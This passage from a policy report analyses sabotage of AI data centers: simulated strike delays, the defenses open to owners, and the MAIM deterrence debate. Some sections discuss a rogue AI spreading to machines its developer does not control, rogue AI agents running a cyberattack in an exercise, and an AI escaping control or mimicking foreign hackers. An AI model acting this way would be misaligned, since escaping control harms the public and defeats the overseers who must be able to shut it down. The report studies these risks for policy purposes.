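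The advantage may also shrink, because Epoch AI expects the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If the leading lab already had half of its country's compute, the attacker would need to destroy only 65% of that compute to leave the lab worse off.

### Which assumptions would reverse the result

The simulated attacks delay AI but do not stop it. This result depends on what the defender does and how AI progress works after the strikes.

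**New compute.** The simulation assumes that the defender builds new sites on the original schedule, whatever the cost. If it instead added a fixed amount each year, equal to its stock on the day of the attack, rather than a growing amount, losing 90% of that stock would delay it by 0.9 years, and the delay would never shrink. If it added nothing, it would never recover. Since the Gulf strikes have already made some investors and insurers hesitate, keeping to the schedule would probably depend on the government.

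Money alone might not be enough to rebuild quickly. In Clancy and Naugle's model, each input has its own delay between when a shortage is discovered and when new capacity arrives. A country that lost many sites at once would also have to order all its new transformers and turbines from the same queue, which is already years long. This could make the real delays longer than the simulated ones, but the lost capacity would eventually be replaced as long as the defender kept building.

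**Algorithms.** Opinions differ on whether software can keep improving when compute doesn't grow. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments need compute. The paper measures progress by the time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes half of the time. A simple version of such a model gives

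growth rate of the time horizon = b × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute,

where r is the gain in algorithms that comes with each unit of growth in compute, and b is how strongly the two together lengthen the time horizon. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Where tasks doubled in length every six months, they would now take a year to do so.

Under this assumption, an attacker that kept a country's compute from growing would gradually slow the country's AI progress almost to a halt. Algorithms would still improve for a while on the surviving chips, but each gain would need more experiments than the last. Sustained strikes would keep the country from developing superintelligence for as long as they continued, an outcome that cannot occur in the simulation.

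To test part of the idea, the paper compared models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute in nearly the same way in both, although their algorithms differ. That supports the link between compute and ability, which is b in the formula. It provides little evidence about r, because comparing finished models does not show how much compute researchers needed to discover better algorithms. The paper calls this assumption contestable because it excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

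If such a singularity is possible, the delays would be shorter. A project close to that point might need only a small surviving cluster to continue, and destroying 90% of its chips would delay it by only months. The evidence does not settle whether such a singularity is possible. This is the most important technical assumption because it determines whether a sustained attack could hold AI back indefinitely or would fail after a few years.

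**Willingness to continue.** A government may decide to stop even though it could rebuild. Delaney's own judgment, not based on a model, is that there is about a 60% chance the United States would back down if it faced a world war after China attacked its AI projects. A small strike that makes the defender give up could achieve more than a large strike against one that keeps rebuilding. But an attack might also convince a government that its rival is dangerous and that AI is worth any sacrifice, in which case it would rebuild faster than private companies would have. The simulation covers only a defender determined to continue.

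### An AI that has spread beyond one owner's sites

Most of this changes if the aim is to stop a particular AI system running on machines its developer does not control. Eliminating that system depends on what compute is left after an attack, while delaying a project depends on the share destroyed.

If the reference campus's 575,000 accelerators are 3% of the world's AI compute, the world has the equivalent of about 19 million. Destroying 90% would leave 1.9 million, enough for about 26,000 racks of 72 chips. The 2-trillion-weight model from the earlier examples fits in the memory of one such rack. An attack that set back AI development by years could therefore leave enough chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model.

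The owners of the machines could still shut them down or erase them if they knew where to look. The search would be easier because five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. The other 29% belongs to many owners in many countries, some of whom might be slow to cooperate or might not notice the intruder.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, examines what a government could do if an AI had spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose three options that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. He describes the study as preliminary.

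A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground can produce an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts power grids and electronics over a huge area. An American test in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away. Such a pulse would also disrupt the computers of hospitals, water systems and food suppliers, and other nuclear powers might take it for the start of an attack.

Delaney thinks that a small number of such explosions could set a country's AI development back by years, but a rogue AI might survive on undamaged machines elsewhere. Covering the whole world would multiply the harm to people and still might not destroy every copy.

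Another option is to shut down the internet, which would stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its copies. Governments have done this within their own borders, as Egypt did for several days in 2011. But the global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that cannot all be turned off from one place, and payments, trade and emergency services depend on it. A shutdown would also leave existing copies running, since a server can compute without a connection, and it would hinder people trying to coordinate a response.

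The remaining option is tool AI, specialized software built to find the rogue AI and disable it or take over the machines it uses. It would do the least physical damage if it worked. But the people releasing it would have to build it before the emergency and trust it to spread through other people's computers. A more capable AI might also defeat it.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a press summary of the study, reports that none of the three extreme measures is a reliable solution, and that all are highly uncertain, risk catastrophic side effects, and could provoke nuclear retaliation. The summary's conclusion does not cover ordinary measures, such as owners cleaning their own servers or utilities cutting power to particular sites. Those do far less harm, but they work only where people can find the AI and agree to act.

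A government may lose valuable time finding out what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the top US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A central need was to establish who or what was behind the attack. If a government mistook the AI's attack for a foreign state's, it might strike that state's data centers while the AI kept running elsewhere.

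## Protecting a data center against attack

Data center owners have long protected their sites against intruders and broken equipment, but rarely against aircraft. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards are about restricting who can enter. Since the strikes of 2026, owners and governments have been considering other defenses. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

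| Defense | Protects against | Does not protect against | Who may lawfully run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards and vetting | intruders, some insiders | anything that flies | the owner |
| Drone detection and jamming | small drones under radio control | drones that need no radio link, missiles | the owner may usually detect, but only authorized agencies may jam or shoot |
| Second power and data lines | one cut line | damage to the buildings, a grid-wide shortage | utilities and telephone companies |
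| Nets, screens and blast walls | small drones, fragments | a direct hit by a large drone or missile | the owner, with building permission |
| Air defense | large drones, some missiles | very large attacks | armed forces |
| Remote siting | weapons of limited range | long-range missiles, sabotage | the owner, with permits |
| Dispersal | the loss of any one site | attacks on many sites | the owner, with permits at each site |
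| Burial | most bombs and drones | insiders, hacking, loss of outside power or cooling | the owner, with permits |

### Fences, guards and security standards

Guarding a campus costs little compared with building one. Staffing ten guard posts around the clock at the reference campus would take 50 guards, five per post, and cost perhaps $5 million a year. The guards would make an attack much harder for a small group of arsonists, but they would do less to stop an employee with a valid pass.

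Published security standards for AI developers are mainly about theft. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels, which rate how well a company could protect its model weights against thieves ranging from amateurs to the most capable governments. Some of the same measures, such as vetting staff and limiting access, also hinder sabotage. But a drone could still destroy the data center of a developer that met the highest level. Uptime's tiers don't cover attacks either.

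The British government has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since 2024, alongside power and water. In the United States, the FBI has increased its contact with data center owners about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government. Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, consider military strikes on American data centers a serious and imminent threat for which neither defense planners nor technology companies are ready, Bisnow reports. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urge governments to spread data centers out, treat them as critical infrastructure and stop treating their security as only a matter of hacking.

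### Spotting a drone and stopping it

Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone. Sellers quote a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions for a system, depending on the size and importance of the site.

The law usually lets a data center's owner do little about a drone it has detected. Aviation law generally forbids companies to jam a drone's signals or shoot it down without official permission. In the United States, destroying a drone is a federal crime, as with any other aircraft, and a separate law bans private jammers. Four federal agencies warned in 2020 that even reading a drone's control signals might break wiretap law. Some federal agencies may stop drones, and Congress extended that power to trained state and local police at the end of 2025. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) calls the legal limits on owners severe, but also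 notes that very few drone incidents at data centers have become public.

Permission to jam wouldn't solve the problem, because some newer drones use no radio control link. Detection alone still has some value. If radar spots a drone 10 kilometers away flying at 180 kilometers an hour, the drone arrives 200 seconds later. That is long enough for staff to reach a shelter and perhaps for a training run to save a checkpoint.

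### Nets, screens and second lines

Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, suggests building screens around generators and ventilation units, and hanging nets or screens overhead to make aerial reconnaissance harder. Screens around power equipment could prevent a lot of downtime for their price, because a transformer costs far less than the servers it supplies but can take more than two years to replace.

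Russia has tried several of these measures. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the authorities began putting up metal frames for netting around a large Moscow substation in August, and that some data centers were already strengthening defenses around their outdoor equipment. Other Russian sites have used metal barriers and smoke screens. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that such measures could not guarantee that a facility would be safe from explosions or debris.

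The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW. He argued that even if shelters, nets, sensors and spare connections add 5–10% to the cost of a site, this is negligible compared with losing 87% of its value and months of operation, according to TechRadar's Norwegian-language report *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing*. He was arguing for the spending, not reporting what a finished project cost. On the reference campus, 5–10% of the $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities would be $0.6–1.2 billion, or $1.9–3.8 billion if he meant to include the servers.

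His figures imply a break-even point. If protection costs a share c of the site's value and a successful attack destroys a share v, the protection pays for itself when it lowers the chance of such an attack, over the life of the site, by more than

c / v.

With c at 5–10% and v at 87%, the threshold is 6–11 percentage points. Yandex, which had three sites hit in four days, would have been well above that threshold if the measures worked. A campus in the American Midwest is probably far below it, unless its owner expects a war with a major power.

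A second power line protects against a different threat, such as the arson in Berlin. High-voltage lines cost several million dollars a mile in the United States, so a 20-mile line might cost around $100 million, or 0.3% of the price of the reference campus. To be of much use, the line has to take a separate route and end at a separate substation, and getting permission for it can take years. Data lines also need separate routes. In 2023 Russia's digital ministry advised government agencies to connect their systems by more than one route and to keep backups at distant sites, according to the Russian business newspaper Kommersant.

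### Air defense

A Patriot battery, the American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, costs roughly $1 billion with its interceptors. That is under 3% of the price of the reference campus, so an AI company could afford one. But only armed forces may operate such weapons, and they have too few for the cities, bases and power plants that already need them. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) counted nearly 3,000 data centers under construction or planned in the United States in late 2025. No country could provide a battery for each of that many sites, though a government might protect the few largest.

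Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, has discussed military protection for data centers with the Defense Ministry, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru. The United Arab Emirates is adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the design of its AI campus.

Air defense reduces the number of hits but does not prevent them all. Ukraine defends Kyiv more heavily than most of its cities, and Russia still struck at least seven data centers there in September. Fast missiles are the hardest weapons to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, states that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles. This is a little too strong, because in 2023 Ukraine used a Patriot to shoot down a Russian Kinzhal, which Russia calls hypersonic. But an owner still could not count on stopping several at once, and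 a major power could launch that many.

### Russia's three classes

In late August 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. The decree covers energy, telecommunications, transport and utilities. According to Antoniuk, the new rules also affect data centers, especially those that serve government agencies and banks.

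After the October strikes, the digital ministry approved recommendations for all data centers, whoever owns them. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* and Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* both describe the classes:

- K1 sites are strategic. Damage to one could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more, and the ministry wants new ones underground or in bunkers.
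- K2 sites run systems that matter to a region or an industry, where a disruption could last four hours or more. Solid buildings above ground are acceptable.
- K3 sites are corporate. Damage mainly hurts the company, and ordinary buildings will do.

Planners choosing a location should also consider the distance to the border, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs, according to Kommersant. Existing sites should be harder to see from the air and have reinforced structures, jamming and drone defenses. A coordination center should link their operators to the army and emergency services. Companies told the newspaper that service prices would rise by about 10% before inflation, and that building additional facilities could take 6 to 12 months.

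The classes depend on how much an outage would hurt the state, not on how much compute a site holds. A campus that only trains AI models could fall into the lowest class, because nobody outside the company would notice if it stopped for four hours. A government that cared about its position in AI would need another criterion, such as how long the accelerators would take to replace.

### Distance

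An owner can also build where few weapons can reach. This is the main protection of most large American campuses, although their owners chose the locations for other reasons, mostly land and power.

Russia's experience shows how hard it is to move data centers later. Some companies were already shifting data from the Moscow region to sites beyond the Urals in 2023. Three years later, around 80% of the country's data centers were still in and around Moscow, according to an estimate by Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business. Customers, staff, power lines and network connections were all there. In October the governor of Kemerovo, a Siberian coal region, proposed putting data centers in its exhausted open-pit mines to protect them from bombs. A pit is open to the sky, so it would mainly shield a building from blast at the sides. Kemerovo's distance from Ukraine, more than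 3,000 kilometers, would probably protect the building better.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend remote sites because distance from cities could keep an attack on a data center from killing the people who live in them. Governments put missile silos far from cities during the Cold War for the same reason. Users would hardly notice the distance, but the owner would have longer power lines and pipelines to guard and would wait longer for replacement parts and specialists. Fewer electricians would live nearby, and the industry already has trouble hiring them.

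### Dispersal

Olshansky, MiroHost's president, doubts that anyone can physically protect a data center in a war zone. He told Stokel-Walker that no fire system can cope with a direct hit, and that two copies are always better than one, however well protected that one is. His company effectively doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack.

The extra cost falls with the number of sites. If an owner has n equal sites and wants to keep its full capacity after losing any one of them, the extra capacity it has to build, as a share of what it needs, is

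1 / (n − 1).

An owner that splits its computing across several equal sites needs enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one. With two sites, that means building 100% extra, as MiroHost found. With five it means 25% extra, which costs about $9.5 billion for a developer that needs the capacity of the reference campus, and with ten it means 11%. The owner also pays for more land, guards and grid connections, loses some of the savings of building big, and has to run its largest training jobs across distant sites.

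Spreading work across regions is a much cheaper form of protection. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, says cloud providers already offer ways to do this, but that many customers ignore them because of the price and the technical effort.

Ukraine has gone furthest in spreading out its government data. Its digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, credits copies in foreign clouds and underground data centers with keeping public services running after the September strikes (UA.News, *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*). On September 27, Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi promised a mix of underground sites, cloud services and storage abroad, but did not list the sites or give a timetable. The government later set aside 518.3 million hryvnias (around $12 million) for reserve sites, servers and backup systems, according to UNN.

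Ukraine is also planning a data center abroad with a diplomatic status like an embassy's. Estonia already stores government data this way in Luxembourg. Ukrainian officials have not chosen a country. UA.News' *Ukraine plans to establish a data center abroad to protect government data* reports that a copy of all the data must stay in Ukraine and that classified information may not leave the country.

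Copying records is cheap, so a government can protect a lot of them with $12 million. An AI developer that cannot afford spare accelerators can spread the ones it has across several sites, but this only makes each loss smaller.

Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports, citing six anonymous people familiar with the matter, that a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi will probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and cooling, and some underground buildings, with the most sensitive data stored inside mountains. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they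 would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

If the other 4 gigawatts went to eight sites of 500 megawatts, destroying one of them would remove a tenth of the total. But the UAE is a small country, and Iran has already hit it repeatedly. Every site would still be within range of the same missiles, so splitting up the compute would only make an attack more expensive.

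### Burying a frontier data center

Burying a data center is the most ambitious defense, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it is impractical for the largest AI projects. They say construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source and show no calculation for either figure.

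The time estimate seems reasonable. If an ordinary campus takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. The closest comparison may be the Jurong Rock Caverns in Singapore, which store oil about 130 meters underground. Construction started in 2007, and the site opened about seven years later, in 2014. The caverns hold 1.47 million cubic meters. The reference campus would need roughly as much space, about 1.3 million cubic meters, if each of its 8,000 racks requires 20 square meters of floor, including power and cooling equipment, under an 8-meter ceiling.

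The cost estimate looks much too high for a campus of this size. Singapore paid about 950 million Singapore dollars (then about $760 million) for the oil caverns, which is 2% of the cost of the reference campus. A data center would cost a good deal more to fit out, because it needs wiring, ventilation and emergency exits that stored oil does not. But burial would raise only the $12 billion cost of buildings, land and utilities, not the cost of the chips. Per megawatt, that $12 billion is close to the average of $11.7 million that the World Economic Forum (2026) quotes from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Even if burial made that part five times as expensive, the total would rise from $38 billion to $86 billion. To reach $300 billion, that part would have to cost 23 times as much as usual.

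The claim is more plausible for a bigger project. A 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion on the surface, or $310 billion if burying it tripled the construction cost. Hendrycks and colleagues may have had a project of that scale in mind. Even then, most of the money would go to things the owner would need even without burial.

The delay is therefore the stronger objection to building underground. If the largest sites kept doubling in size every ten months, a project delayed four years by digging would open when the largest surface sites were about 28 times bigger than on its original opening date. The owner could plan for a larger site from the start, but would have to guess years ahead how much power and cooling the chips would need. Hendrycks and colleagues add that enlarging a finished underground site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult.

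An owner can avoid most of the digging by using an existing mine. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. One of the largest is the Lefdal mine in Norway, which uses cold water from a fjord and has advertised room for about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the reference campus. Few places have a big dry mine next to plentiful water and power. Vodafone Ukraine also plans an underground data center, but Interfax-Ukraine's *Vodafone mobile operator to build underground data center in Ukraine* gives neither its size nor its cost. These projects suggest that burial is practical for government records and telephone networks, but nobody has shown that it works at a gigawatt.

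Burying a data center would not protect it completely. In June 2025 American bombers attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain, with bombs that burrow into rock before they explode. Experts still disagree about how much of the plant survived. A buried campus would also need to bring in a gigawatt of electricity and get rid of a gigawatt of heat, and much of the equipment for both would normally be at the surface. Burial would protect the $26 billion of servers and network equipment, so an attack might cause an outage instead of destroying the accelerators. A spare transformer would then help more than extra depth. Burial also wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff, and saboteurs could act during the years of construction.

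Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centers at all, because they think deterrence depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable.

### Sites that outsiders cannot switch off

The measures that protect a campus from an enemy also make it harder for a government to shut down. A government would have to disconnect both lines to a campus with two power lines, and a campus with its own power plant can run without the utility. Another World Economic Forum article describes on-site plants that can run a data center at full capacity indefinitely, but they can do so only while fuel and parts keep arriving. The Texas rule that lets a utility disconnect a large new site would not stop the computers at such a campus while its own plant kept running.

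The authorities would then need the owner's cooperation, control of the gas supply, or police who can get past the guards. With dispersal, they would also have to act in several places at once, possibly in several countries. If AI developers obtained the kind of diplomatic protection that Ukraine wants for its foreign data center, the host country's police might have no right to enter.

An owner can shut down a buried campus as easily as one on the surface. Shutting it down becomes difficult when the owner refuses or has lost control of the systems. Before approving a self-contained site, governments could require an independent, regularly tested way to cut its power, which would have to be secured against misuse by attackers. Russia's August decree offers a legal route, since officials who can take over a badly defended facility can presumably also order it to stop. But that power applies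 when an operator protects its site too little, and a government worried about a dangerous AI system would need it most at a very well-defended site.

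## The threat of sabotage as deterrence between states

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect harmful consequences. A government that expected its rivals to wreck any AI project that came close to giving it dominance might never start one, so no attack would be needed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

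### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely way to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help and each generation builds the next. A state that ran one alone might pull so far ahead that even countries with nuclear weapons could not resist it. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Either outcome would endanger rivals, so they have a reason to intervene before the project succeeds.

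*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. A government that knows this should expect a bid for dominance to fail and perhaps to start a conflict.

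Delaney separates the paper's forecast from its recommendation. The paper predicts that rivals will keep any one state from building superintelligence alone. It recommends that states preserve this balance, arguing that developing AI slowly and together under mutual threat is safer than racing.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts only that MAIM "will become the default regime". This more cautious claim fits the evidence better. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, one of MAIM's main critics, found that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to think in these terms by early 2026. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which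 putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

### From spying to strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's possible responses to a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder. The state starts with quiet measures and moves up only if they fail, which gives the rival several chances to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on such a project a maiming attack, and they think missiles will probably be unnecessary.

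| Rung | What the state does | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | finds out how far the project has got | North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files from South Korea's military data center in 2016 |
| Covert sabotage | slows the project without admitting it | Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010 |
| Overt cyberattack | visibly disables the project | Ukrainian hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data center in 2024 |
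| Physical strikes | destroys data centers | the strikes of 2026 in the Gulf, Iran, Ukraine and Russia |
| Wider hostilities | threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | none over an AI project |

War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025) describes the Korean and Russian hacking cases. States have evidently taken every step on the escalation ladder except the last against computers or a weapons program. None of these attackers seem to have been trying to stop a rival from building more advanced AI.

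Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the ladder to stay stable by itself, so they recommend several measures:

- Governments should tell each other which projects would provoke which responses.
- They should develop cyberattacks that can disable a dangerous project, so that nobody needs missiles.
- Companies should build the largest data centers far from cities.
- States should learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, at first by spying and later through inspections, perhaps with the help of AI.
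- Nobody should fortify a project so heavily that rivals can no longer stop it.

The last measure complicates computer security. Delaney says a supporter of MAIM would want AI companies to stop short of the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that governments could spy on each other's projects and disable them by hacking. But the MAIM paper also wants to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Companies would therefore have to keep criminals out while remaining open to Chinese or American intelligence services, and nobody has shown how to do that.

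### Compared with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power carries out its threat after the event it fears, but under MAIM a state acts beforehand, because afterwards it may be too weak to do anything.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three. The table compares their points with the closest replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

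| Nuclear deterrence | AI, according to the critics | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable red line | progress toward superintelligence is gradual | a vague line can still deter |
| States can see an attack coming | a project may be hidden, or hard to judge | inspections can add to what spies learn |
| The victim knows who attacked | an AI could imitate another country's hackers | the risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
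| Enough weapons survive to strike back | nobody knows what would survive an AI attack | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
| A counterattack almost surely devastates the enemy | companies can rebuild or move their training runs | raising the cost of a race is useful too |
| The weapons do not launch themselves | an AI might escape control | this gives even allies a reason to object |
| Both sides understand the situation | governments have not adopted the idea | norms will change as the stakes become clear |

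The replies about attribution and retaliation are sound but incomplete. Sabotage can wreck a training run even if nobody knows who did it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack does this poorly because the victim might take it for an accident or blame the wrong country.

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM requires both sides to be able to strike first and to stand ready to do it. He thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM has a more limited purpose than MAD, because it only has to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

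They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which is a closer parallel than MAD. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear program and decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. States do sometimes use force to keep a rival from getting a decisive weapon, but these cases give little reason to expect them to attack a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

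### A red line that both sides can see

*Refining MAIM* (2025) is a paper by David Abecassis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It tests the proposal against seven conditions from the literature on deterrence, which amount to five requirements: a clear red line, a way to see a rival cross it, the means to respond, the will to respond, and a loss large enough to outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

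Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at fleets of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react, because a country might go very quickly from permissible use of such systems to a decisive weapon. Progress toward the line is also gradual, since each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more. A country can therefore approach it by what strategists call salami slicing, taking small steps that don't individually justify an attack.

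Companies also rarely develop AI research ability separately from other abilities. A model that writes better software is also better at AI research, and developers can improve it long after training by giving it new tools. A government that banned dangerous capabilities might therefore also ban a better programming assistant. For this reason, MIRI wants to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments can observe both much more easily than a model's abilities, but everybody would have to give up some harmless AI as well.

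Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would lead a member to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it expected no response at all.

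Both examples involve obviously hostile acts, which a leader who wants to stay safe can avoid. Training an AI model, by contrast, is ordinary business. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people see it as legitimate and would see a missile strike on a data center as outrageous. Ambiguity would probably deter better once governments had held talks and agreed on what kind of project is a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such talks, and also note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

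### Seeing a rival cross the line

A threat to stop a project is of little use if the state making it cannot tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China could reliably tell when that is.

Chips, data centers and total compute are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less computing infrastructure than the leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Research also takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites, and governments can spread false information about their progress. An agent who spies on a rival's progress can also steal its technology, so the rival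 has good reason to treat both as theft.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a government watches 20 projects, one of which is about to produce superintelligence, and judges each one correctly 90% of the time. On average it gets 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false.

A government might attack anyway, because the stakes are so high. Let q be the chance that the rival really is about to gain dominance, D the harm that would follow, and W the harm of the war that an attack would start. If the attack would certainly work, a coldly calculating leader attacks when

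q > W / D.

If a leader thinks domination would be ten times as bad as the war, a 10% suspicion is enough to justify the attack, and in the example above a single alarm raises suspicion to about 32%. A leader who thinks the attack has only an even chance of working needs a suspicion of 20%, which is still below that level. Arnold adds that each side knows the other is reasoning this way, which gives both a motive to strike first.

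Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence. They argue that states would spy badly and panic even without MAIM, which at least adds talks, agreed steps and inspections. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not show that inspections would come in time. MIRI considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but cannot identify those projects without inspections. A government could avoid this by threatening something else, such as unrelated industries, though that would look a lot like blackmail.

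Much of this dispute is about how fast AI would improve. Arnold worries about a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days, a case the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. No government could notice that and respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, which would leave time to act. Mazarr expects an even more gradual process, in which superintelligence arrives through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and discoveries take years to turn into products or weapons. A rival would then never have to choose between attacking and being conquered. MAIM makes sense only if AI improves slowly enough for rivals to react but quickly enough to frighten them.

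### The means to stop a project

A maiming attack has to cause more than a minor setback, but the victim can often rebuild or move the work elsewhere. Tampering with a training run also has limited effect. Developers track a model's performance closely, so MIRI expects them to notice and return to an earlier checkpoint.

Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage by computer, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a project's accelerators, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, the project would still run at 94% of its former speed. Abecassis has also taken part in exercises that simulate an AI race between the governments of the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides, but they carried on. He had not seen hacking, or even strikes, halt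 development, though he warns that the sample is small.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that physical attacks could do it either. They think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The simulated strikes on compute hit fewer targets but caused only delays, which were shorter when the attack came late. This is a serious problem for MAIM because its red line comes late.

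Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would slow a determined state's project, force the state to spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. They do not claim that it would stop the state for good. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a delay is enough to deter anyone, and less about what sabotage can do.

Better protection against sabotage could make a crisis between states more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence in the spirit of MAIM over a race, but warns about projects that become very hard to hack or sabotage covertly. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and states could go straight from spying to war.

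### The will to carry out the threat

A government that attacks a rival's AI project has to expect a response. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China might risk nuclear war even by hacking an American AI project, and would run a greater risk by firing missiles. China designed its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who detected one could not be sure which kind of warhead it carried. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of being dominated later to avoid the risk of being destroyed now.

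Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American nuclear threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If the threat deters cyberattacks on the power grid, it may also deter maiming attacks on data centers, particularly since large ones share that grid with cities. The example therefore supports their claim about red lines but weakens their claim that states would be willing to carry out maiming attacks.

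The United States could also try to make China's threat ineffective. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardens its data centers and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements.

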